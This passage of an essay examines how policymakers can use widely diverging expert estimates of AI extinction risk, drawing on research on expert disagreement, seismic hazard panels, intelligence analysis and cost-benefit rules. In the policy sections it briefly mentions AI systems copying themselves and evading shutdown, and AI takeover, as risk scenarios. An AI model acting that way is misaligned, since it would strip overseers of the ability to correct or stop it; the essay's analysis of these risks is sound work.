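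The argument from asymmetric penalties is the weakest of their reasons. Under the log score, a forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens can never recover, but the score still doesn't reward reporting the higher end of one's range, and the tournament's forecasts about 2100 were unpaid. Some people might still have learned from ordinary questions to avoid very small numbers, but evidently not everyone did, since seven answers were zero and many were near one in a million.

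Other considerations suggest that the estimates are too low. The tournament's superforecasters and experts both underestimated how fast AI would improve, which is the only shared error about AI anyone has been able to check. That error was about capabilities rather than deaths, but most accounts of extinction require capable AI, so people who expect slow progress will tend to give lower estimates for this century. Researchers who build AI for a living may also be reluctant to believe that their work could kill everyone, and some people may lower their answers to avoid sounding alarmist.

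One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that several forecasters with outstanding records gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that these forecasters might belong to the same community.

Splitting the risk into steps can also lower the estimate, because many people hesitate to give probabilities near 100%, and each lower answer reduces the product. A respondent who had no idea and answered 50% to all six of Bates's questions would get 1.6%, the same as the essay's headline figure.

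The evidence that estimates are biased upward is strongest for people who chose to work on AI safety or who volunteer their estimates in public. It is much weaker for superforecasters. Nobody can say with confidence whether an average over all these groups is biased upward or downward.

That uncertainty does not make the risk smaller. Suppose an official has nothing better to go on than an average of 3%, and thinks its shared bias in log-odds is equally likely to be upward or downward, with a standard deviation of 1.5 (a factor of 4.5 in odds). The probability she should act on is the mean over the possible biases, about 6.7%. This is more than double the average because correcting an underestimate adds more percentage points than correcting an overestimate of the same size in log-odds removes. If she has good reason to think the experts' odds are about ten times too high, and is just as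 unsure of the exact factor, the result is about 0.9%.

She may also have other reasons to start with a very low probability, in which case estimates she distrusts should hardly change it. But those reasons would be an argument about AI, which critics would have to make separately from the complaint that the experts disagree.

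## What expert disagreement has meant in other fields

An average of AI forecasts could contain a large shared bias that nobody can detect yet, because the outcome is unknown. In medicine, economics and geopolitics, outcomes are often known within months or years, so researchers have been able to check how experts' disagreement relates to their accuracy.

### Whether competent experts must agree

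The psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued in 1974 that agreement with other experts is a necessary condition of expertise. If two experts both know the one right answer to a question, they will agree, so experts who contradict each other can't all have the skill they claim. But he found sizable disagreements among the medical pathologists he studied.

James Shanteau, also a psychologist, thought his colleagues were too easily puzzled by such findings. When two financial experts make different recommendations about the same investment, researchers tend to wonder whether either is competent. Shanteau replied that experts in hard fields can disagree without being incompetent, and he quoted writers who considered disagreement necessary, including one who wrote in 1936 that "The history of scholarship is a record of disagreements."

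Einhorn's condition is too strict if it requires near-perfect agreement. Suppose two people each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. They are both right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on only 68%, yet either would be well worth consulting. Two people who are each right only 20% of the time, again independently, also agree on 68%, so the rate of agreement can't show whether a pair is good or terrible.

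### When agreement predicts accuracy

It can show more if we know that the group does better than chance. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) prove this for yes-or-no questions in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*. Let p be the chance that some benchmark person is right, and let pᵢ be the chance that person i is right. If their errors are independent, they agree on an expected share of cases equal to

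pᵢp + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − p)

Suppose a benchmark judge is right with probability p, and two people i and j are right with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ. The difference between j's and i's rates of agreement with the benchmark is (pⱼ − pᵢ)(2p − 1), so the more accurate person agrees with it more often only if p is above 0.5. If the benchmark is right 80% of the time, someone who is right 90% of the time agrees with it on 74% of cases, and someone who is right 60% of the time agrees on 56%. If the benchmark is right only 30% of the time, the more accurate person agrees on 34% of cases and the less accurate one on 46%.

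In practice nobody knows who would make a good benchmark, so Kurvers and colleagues compared each person with everyone else. The same result holds as long as the others are right more than half the time on average. They then tested it on four sets of judgments with known correct answers.

| Task | People and cases | Correlation between similarity to others and accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting breast cancer | 101 radiologists, 155 mammograms | 0.56 |
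| Detecting skin cancer | 40 dermatologists, 108 images | 0.83 |
| Forecasting geopolitical events | 90 forecasters, 94 events | 0.84 |
| Saying which of two cities is larger | 99 people, 1,000 questions | 0.84 |

People who did well gave similar answers, while people who did badly made different mistakes from one another. Between 20 and 30 decisions per person were enough to identify the better judges without knowing the right answers. This supports consulting experts who disagree, because the pattern of their disagreement can help show whom to believe.

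But the method found people who were better overall, not those who solved the cases that most people got wrong. On those cases, people who were more similar to others were no more likely to be right. Relying on the more confident person doesn't solve the problem either. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) paired up people who had worked separately on a perceptual task and took the more confident person's answer. The pairs usually did better than the better individual. But when most participants were wrong, the more confident answer was the worse choice, because confidence depended on how many people gave an answer, not on whether it was correct.

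The method would have very little disagreement to work with if we applied it to extinction. Three quarters of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the risk by 2100 at 12% or less, so if we turn their estimates into yes-or-no predictions, nearly everyone says no. If that answer is wrong, similarity to others fails as a guide to accuracy. Kurvers and colleagues also warn that the relationship between similarity and accuracy can break down when errors are more closely correlated within some subgroups than others. AI safety researchers and superforecasters may well be such subgroups, since each has its own reading and habits of argument.

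The mathematician Roger Cooke studied expert panels whose estimates could be compared with the true values, and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well their panel performed (*Wisdom or Madness*, 2025). This is compatible with the results on individuals, because those results compare each person with colleagues in the same group, and a whole group can agree on a mistake. Cooke also found that the experts' percentage errors were very fat-tailed, meaning that a few were enormous, which makes it hard for an average to stabilize as more experts are added.

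Given Cooke's result, a wide spread of estimates is weak grounds for calling a forecast bad, and agreement among AI experts would be equally weak grounds for trusting one.

### Economic forecasters

Economists have long records of many people forecasting the same quantities, so they can check whether errors grow when forecasters disagree more. Many have used disagreement as a stand-in for uncertainty, mostly because surveys usually collect only a single best guess from each person. Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros examined this practice in 1987, using an American survey in which forecasters had also given probabilities for different ranges of inflation and output. They found that the spread of the best guesses tended to understate the uncertainty the forecasters expressed. Best guesses may be close together only because forecasters conform.

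Disagreement among forecasters also seems only weakly linked to their actual errors. Among regular participants in one group of American forecasts, the correlation between the spread of the forecasts and the average size of the errors was at most 0.33 across six economic variables, and was not close to statistically significant. A wider spread raises the average individual error even when the mean forecast is no worse, so we would expect some positive correlation anyway.

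The economists' experience suggests that the spread of AI estimates is a poor measure of how wrong the median is. The spread may even understate the uncertainty. If each forecaster in the tournament had also given a range, the ranges might have extended well beyond the differences between their best guesses.

### Two studies of the same nuclear plants

Earthquake specialists have had to give advice that may take centuries to prove right or wrong. Large earthquakes are so uncommon in the eastern United States that scientists don't fully understand what causes them there, as Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) explain in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*. Engineers still need to know how strong a nuclear plant should be, so a probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates how likely the shaking at a site is to exceed each of several levels in a given period.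 It combines estimates of the location, frequency and size of earthquakes with a model of how the shaking weakens as it travels.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted early on that experts would disagree about these inputs. Its *Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1980) kept each expert's assumptions and the resulting hazard separate so that reviewers could see the differences. Two much larger studies followed in 1989. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one for the NRC, covering the 69 sites with operating nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. It questioned experts individually about both kinds of input and combined their answers. The other, by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which works for the power industry, covered most of the same sites. EPRI put its earthquake specialists into teams, and its own analysts chose and weighted the models of how shaking travels.

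The two studies' mean estimates of the hazard differed significantly at most sites, while their medians differed much less. The NRC later noted that individual experts within each study had also differed significantly. The gap between the studies affected policy and caused what Budnitz and colleagues call "considerable consternation".

The mean of experts' estimates can be far above the median when one estimate is much higher than the rest. In an invented example, four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 4,800, which is 21 times as high.

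The inputs of the fifth expert on Livermore's ground-motion panel attracted this kind of attention. The US Department of Energy (DOE) had to decide how to handle them for its own nuclear facilities. Its *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) compares Livermore's results for the Savannah River Site with and without him, alongside EPRI's. It also includes draft results from a new Livermore study of the site, which had a narrower range of uncertainty about ground motion and significantly lower mean hazard estimates. The fifth expert had changed his model by then, but this probably made little difference at Savannah River, which sits on deep soil. The specialists on where and how often earthquakes happen had also revised their answers. *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Sobel, 1994) reports that the laboratory then questioned both groups of experts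 again to improve their estimates of uncertainty, and updated its figures for all 69 sites.

So part of the disagreement came from how the laboratory had asked its questions and combined the answers, and that part could be reduced without waiting for an earthquake. The lower estimates were not necessarily more accurate. The case shows what people can do about disagreement, but it is a poor test of whether disagreement predicts error because the true hazard is still unknown.

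### Treating the spread as something to represent

In 1993 the NRC, the DOE and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, whose seven members wrote the 1997 recommendations. Some of the people involved at first wanted the committee to resolve the differences between the two studies, but it chose to recommend a better method for future studies without trying to establish which of the two was correct.

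In the abstract of its report, the committee attributes differences between such studies to procedure and not to earth science. It is more careful elsewhere, listing differences in both inputs and procedures among the key reasons for the gap in the executive summary, and admitting in the introduction that no completely satisfactory explanation had emerged. The more careful version is probably the one to believe, since the committee did not carry out a forensic review of either study.

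Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998), in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, summarise the procedure and distinguish four things that people may mean by consensus:

1. Every expert believes in the same model or the same value.
2. Every expert gives the same probability distribution for an uncertain quantity.
3. The experts agree that a combined distribution represents their panel.
4. They agree that a combined distribution represents the whole informed scientific community.

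The committee aimed for the fourth, which it expected to be the easiest to reach, since seismologists who will never agree about the cause of an earthquake may still agree on how opinion in their field is divided. For the most complex and contested questions, a small team called the technical facilitator/integrator runs a series of workshops. The experts explain particular models, question one another, and restate opposing arguments until their opponents accept the summary. Each expert then gives a personal estimate and an estimate of what the informed community believes. The results should cover the "center, the body, and the range" of informed interpretations.

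This changes how much influence an outlier has. One earlier study included an expert who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the scale used, would occur throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting gives that view one fifth of the total weight. But if the panel members, including the outlier, agree that only one specialist in a hundred would support it, the team can give it a weight of one in a hundred. In the invented example above, this would lower the mean from 21 times the other experts' estimate to about twice. The committee reserves this treatment for experts whose views are far from everyone else's and who can't support them with data or reasoning the others find solid.

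This rule would not narrow estimates of AI extinction much, because in both the AI Impacts surveys and the tournament, more than one person gave estimates at each end of the range. A facilitator would also have to decide who belongs to the informed community. Seismologists can mostly recognise one another by training, but people who study AI risk disagree about whether the relevant experts are superforecasters, machine learning researchers or safety researchers, and the centre of the distribution depends on which group is chosen.

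The procedure also sets a modest standard for success. The committee wanted results that would stay stable for five to ten years unless important new information appeared, but a panel that shares a bias can also produce very stable results. The National Academies panel that reviewed the report agreed that careful choice of experts and skilful discussion could improve such studies, but it attributed the promise of stability to the committee.

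According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, US rules require an analysis of the uncertainty in the earthquake ground motion for which a nuclear plant must be able to shut down safely. Expert disagreement doesn't excuse an applicant from giving an estimate.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Budnitz and colleagues thought their procedure would work equally well for volcanoes, floods and climate change. Defenders of extinction estimates could argue that it would work for AI too, and they would be right that another safety-critical field has used expert judgment even when estimates varied widely. But the earthquake specialists had several advantages.

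Earthquake scientists get feedback, but slowly. Every large earthquake brings major new insights, according to the committee, and smaller ones let scientists compare predicted shaking with recordings. Weather forecasters get even more feedback of this kind, and their probabilities have matched how often the weather they predicted occurred. AI forecasters get quick feedback on test scores and some on dangerous behaviour, but none on how often such behaviour leads to extinction.

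Seismologists also have partial data on earthquakes themselves, from instrumental records, historical accounts and traces of ancient earthquakes in the ground. The committee imagines having thousands of years of records for a single site, which would remove nearly all the uncertainty that comes from ignorance and leave only chance variation from year to year. No comparable record could exist for human extinction by AI, because it could happen only once.

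The most important difference is probably that earthquake experts agree on how the factors combine to determine the risk. They may dispute how quickly shaking fades with distance, but anyone who learned that it fades more slowly than they thought would raise their estimate for a distant site. The forecasters in the adversarial collaboration had no such shared model and did not even agree on whether very fast economic growth would be a sign of more risk from AI or less.

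## What policy can do with a wide range

A government that asks experts how likely AI is to cause extinction gets answers ranging from 0.01% to 50%. Unlike a nuclear regulator, it has no shared model for choosing among them, but it still has to decide whether to fund research, require tests or restrict what companies may build.

### Whether to use the numbers at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to ignore surveys that only report researchers' aggregate estimates. They want every forecast to explain its process and evidence clearly, because officials have to justify burdensome policies to the people affected. They argue that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and adopt measures that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". They are less strict about lower-stakes policies,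 such as preparing for economic disruption, where they think forecasts don't need to satisfy every reasonable person.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants restrictions. A reader who commented on their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a government should also check that its policies would help if the risk is high. This second point is hard to dismiss, because a voluntary reporting scheme might do some good if AI is safe and be nearly useless if it is not.

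Legal scholars also disagree about the burden of proof. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks now because regulation would delay extraordinary benefits. It also cites Cass Sunstein, whose work critics of precaution often use, but who accepts a large margin of safety when a risk is catastrophic and nobody can determine its probability, as long as regulators choose the least costly means. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the same uncertainty by favoring the protection of freedom.

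Hickman replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that officials who drop the numbers will still act on somebody's guess. Their essay claims that restrictions would increase existential risk and recommends policies compatible with a range of estimates, and she asks how large the increase would be and what the range is. She also wants forecasters to stake their reputations on their forecasts, so that people who keep being surprised by AI progress lose credibility when they call it hype. This can hold people accountable for forecasts of progress, but it has not yet done so for forecasts of extinction, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

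Karger makes a more modest case in 80,000 Hours' *What superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He notes that people at congressional hearings on AI often assume the risk is big enough to matter without giving a figure. With a reference set of estimates, people can say whether they are more or less worried than the experts and explain what they think the experts missed. He compares this to the regular surveys of inflation forecasts that economists have run since the 1960s. But inflation forecasts can be checked much sooner than forecasts of AI extinction. Karger also concedes that a policymaker can hardly rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online, and would find it easier to trust analysts who explain the mechanisms. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks officials need reasons. He disagrees with them mainly about whether the numbers add anything.

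### Probability and confidence

Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, President Obama's advisers put the chance that bin Laden was there at anything from 30 or 40% to 95%. Obama found this confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, use the case to argue that an official can always condense such a range into one number. But a single number doesn't show how sound its basis is. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, call this confidence, and divide it into three parts:

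- **Basis in evidence:** how far the estimate rests on facts about the case, as opposed to prior assumptions.
- **Range of reasonable opinion:** how widely sensible people could differ about the right estimate.
- **Responsiveness to new information:** how much further study is likely to change the estimate in the time available.

Weak evidence matters ethically when a policy harms people, even if it does not affect an expected-value calculation. In 2007 American analysts were virtually certain that a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar was part of a weapons programme, but they could not find the rest of it and reported low confidence. President Bush decided not to strike because his policy on pre-emptive attacks required an imminent threat. Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar standard to restrictions on AI.

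When experts' estimates differ widely, policymakers have reason to ask why. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. When Obama asked about the gap, Morell explained that the agency's mistakes about Iraqi weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence.

Responsiveness matters most for deciding when to act. Obama first asked for more intelligence on the compound, and ordered the raid after analysts had run out of practical ways to get it. The evidence was still inconclusive, but waiting longer risked losing the target. At al-Kibar, waiting carried little risk because the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon.

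Narayanan and Kapoor cite this framework and say that AI forecasts do badly on evidence and on range of opinion. They leave out responsiveness, which bears on whether to wait for more information. Answering even the best short-term question in the adversarial collaboration would barely narrow the gap between the two sides, and Karger sees no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement. If the disagreement is that persistent, a government gains little by postponing a decision until the experts agree. It might still wait for events, such as an AI system evading shutdown outside a test. Whether waiting is safe depends on how soon AI could become dangerous, and the two sides disagreed about that by centuries.

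Officials may find it hard to act while experts disagree, even when they would learn nothing by waiting. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security professionals scenarios about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. They randomly varied the probability and each part of confidence, then asked the professionals to rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that decision makers should gather more information before acting.

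| | More study could change the estimate | More study would probably not change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysts disagree substantially | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts mostly agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

In the right-hand column, disagreement raised support for delay by 0.7 points even though the analysts expected to learn little. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this caution sensible. But experts might disagree about AI for decades, so the same caution could postpone a decision indefinitely.

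### One measure at three levels of risk

Suppose the US government could spend $50 billion on safety testing that would cut the risk of extinction by a hundredth of its current level, for example from 1% to 0.99%. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. The benefit of the testing is that sum multiplied by the risk and by one hundredth. Suppose also that a strict limit on AI development would halve the risk but cost $20 trillion in lost growth. The costs and effects of both policies are invented.

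| Estimated risk | Benefit of testing | Worth $50 billion? | Benefit of the limit | Worth $20 trillion? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | $3.4 billion | No | $170 billion | No |
| 1% | $340 billion | Yes | $17 trillion | No |
| 10% | $3.4 trillion | Yes | $170 trillion | Yes |

The testing programme is worth its cost if the risk is above about 0.15%, and the limit is worth its cost if the risk is above about 1.2%. If the programme cost only $1 billion, it would be worthwhile at all three estimates. The tournament's superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.38% and its AI experts gave 3%, which is eight times higher. Both groups would choose the $50 billion programme, but only the experts would choose the limit.

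Other assumptions can matter as much as the probability. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* uses the superforecasters' estimates, a value of $7 million per life and a 3% annual discount rate. It calculates that reducing the risk of AI extinction before 2100 by a hundredth would be worth $10.5 billion to the US government, though its author had not checked the workings. Without the discount, the figure would be about $105 billion. Applying a similar discount to the example would raise the two thresholds to roughly 1.5% and 12%, so the superforecasters would reject both measures.

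The value of a life is also open to dispute. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) criticises the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner for a cost-benefit analysis of the chance that a particle accelerator might destroy the world. Posner valued a life at $50,000 and picked his figure for the accelerator's yearly benefits "out of the air". Other methods give a value of about $5 million per life, a hundred times as much.

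Narayanan and Kapoor worry instead that people who treat extinction as almost infinitely bad will let a tiny probability override everything else. The example avoids this by counting only living Americans, at the usual value per life. At a risk of one in a million, the testing programme would be worth just $34 million. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should rely on this kind of ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and that it already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. But it can also justify drastic action. Narayanan and Kapoor note that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify measures such as stopping AI development, so they insist on evidence for the 1%.

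Economists who use more detailed models also find that spending is easier to justify than stopping. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. In most of Jones's scenarios, that value justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even with no value placed on future generations.

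*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares the risk of extinction with the growth that AI might bring. Even if AI raised growth to 30% a year, developing it would be worthwhile only if a one-off risk of extinction at the moment of AI takeover were below 0.28%. That threshold lies between the median estimate of the sceptics in the collaboration, 0.12%, and that of the superforecasters. By contrast, in the paper's model, paying at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid the risk is worthwhile even at the low probabilities, around 1%, that the paper attributes to LeCun. However, this result assumes that the payment removes the danger completely, which no real programme could guarantee.

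The effect of a measure is therefore also uncertain, and officials cannot work it out from a p(doom) alone. A second reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of asteroids. If people would certainly deflect any large asteroid, the chance of extinction from one is close to zero, but scrapping the means of deflection would raise it. Similarly, a forecaster may give AI a low probability of causing extinction because she expects governments and companies to take precautions. Her low estimate is not an argument against those precautions. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here, but an official could ask forecasters for two estimates, one with the measure and one without.

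Asking for both would also show whether forecasters expect a measure to backfire, as Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would. Suppose the limit on development has a 60% chance of halving the risk and a 40% chance of increasing it by half. It would then cut the risk by a tenth on average, and would be worth $20 trillion only if the risk were above 5.9%. If it were more likely to increase the risk than to reduce it, a higher p(doom) would be a stronger reason to reject it.

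### What learning the answer would be worth

Suppose an official thinks there is a 90% chance that 0.01% is the right estimate, a 9% chance that 1% is, and a 1% chance that 10% is. Her mean estimate is 0.2%, so she should reject the $20 trillion limit but fund the $50 billion programme, even though she thinks the programme will probably be a waste of money.

If she could find out which estimate is right before deciding, she would cancel the testing programme in the 90% of cases where the risk is 0.01%. That would save $46.6 billion, so knowing the right estimate is worth about $42 billion on average. She would change her mind about the limit only if the risk were 10%, which has a 1% chance. The change would then bring a net gain of $150 trillion, so knowing the right estimate is worth $1.5 trillion on average. For the $1 billion version of the programme, knowing it is worth nothing, because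 she would fund the programme whichever estimate was right.

Nobody can get a certain answer, and partial answers are much less useful. The leading crux in the collaboration was whether evaluators would find that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Neither answer would move the estimates of Blake or Yael, the typical pair, across a threshold for the testing programme or the limit, so learning it would not change their choices.

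A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1%, where the testing programme isn't worthwhile, to 1%, where its net benefit is $290 billion. According to Karger, the sceptics put the chance of a yes at about 1%. An official who shared these views should be willing to pay up to about $2.9 billion to learn the answer before deciding on the programme. The answer to a question can therefore be worth a lot to a government even if it barely narrows the disagreement between experts.

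### Rules that use the whole range

The official's weights of 90%, 9% and 1% are as open to challenge as any p(doom). If she gave the three estimates equal weight, her mean would be 3.7% and she would also choose the limit. She might prefer a rule that needs no weights, and Manski (2013) discusses two in *Public Policy in an Uncertain World*. Under maximin, she would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, she would choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved.

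If she funds the $50 billion programme and the risk is 0.01%, her regret is $46.6 billion. If she refuses and the risk is 10%, her regret is $3.35 trillion. Under minimax regret, she should therefore fund it. When a measure's benefit is proportional to the risk, as it is here, following this rule is the same as acting on the midpoint between the lowest and highest estimates. Following maximin is the same as acting on the highest estimate.

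| Rule | Risk it acts on | $50 billion programme | $20 trillion limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful even if the risk is negligible | About zero | Only if it has other benefits | Only if it has other benefits |
| Mean with the official's weights | 0.2% | Yes | No |
| Mean with equal weights | 3.7% | Yes | Yes |
| Minimax regret | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin | 10% | Yes | Yes |

Minimax regret and maximin don't require choosing weights, but they give the most extreme forecasters too much influence. A single estimate of 50% would raise the midpoint from 5% to 25%, even if a thousand other experts had said 1% or less. Someone who thinks the limit could increase the risk would also have to count that increase among the limit's worst outcomes, and maximin might then rule out the limit.

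Narayanan and Kapoor's rule has the opposite weakness, because it uses only the lowest estimate. Under this rule, the government would reject even the $1 billion version of the programme unless the testing had other benefits, such as preventing ordinary cyberattacks. If the risk were 1%, the government would give up $340 billion in benefits to save $1 billion. The rule is much easier to defend for the limit, which imposes large and certain losses on people who may reasonably doubt that there is any danger.

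### How tournament participants divided the money

The organisers of the 2022 tournament also asked participants how they would divide resources among the main threats to humanity. Separate questions covered an extra $10,000, 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share in every case but one. After the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second when dividing the $50 billion.

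The superforecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 a 4% chance and an AI catastrophe a 2.13% chance. They still put AI first for extra money and researchers, perhaps because they thought it was more neglected. That would also fit the exception, the $50 billion question, in which no risk had any funding yet.

These answers are good evidence that people can disagree about the size of the risk and still agree that more research on it would be useful. They are weaker evidence of agreement on how much to spend, because the organisers fixed each budget in advance and participants gave up nothing by allocating it. The organisers also did not ask about restrictions. A superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.38% could, without contradiction, give AI the largest share of a research budget and oppose a $20 trillion limit on its development.
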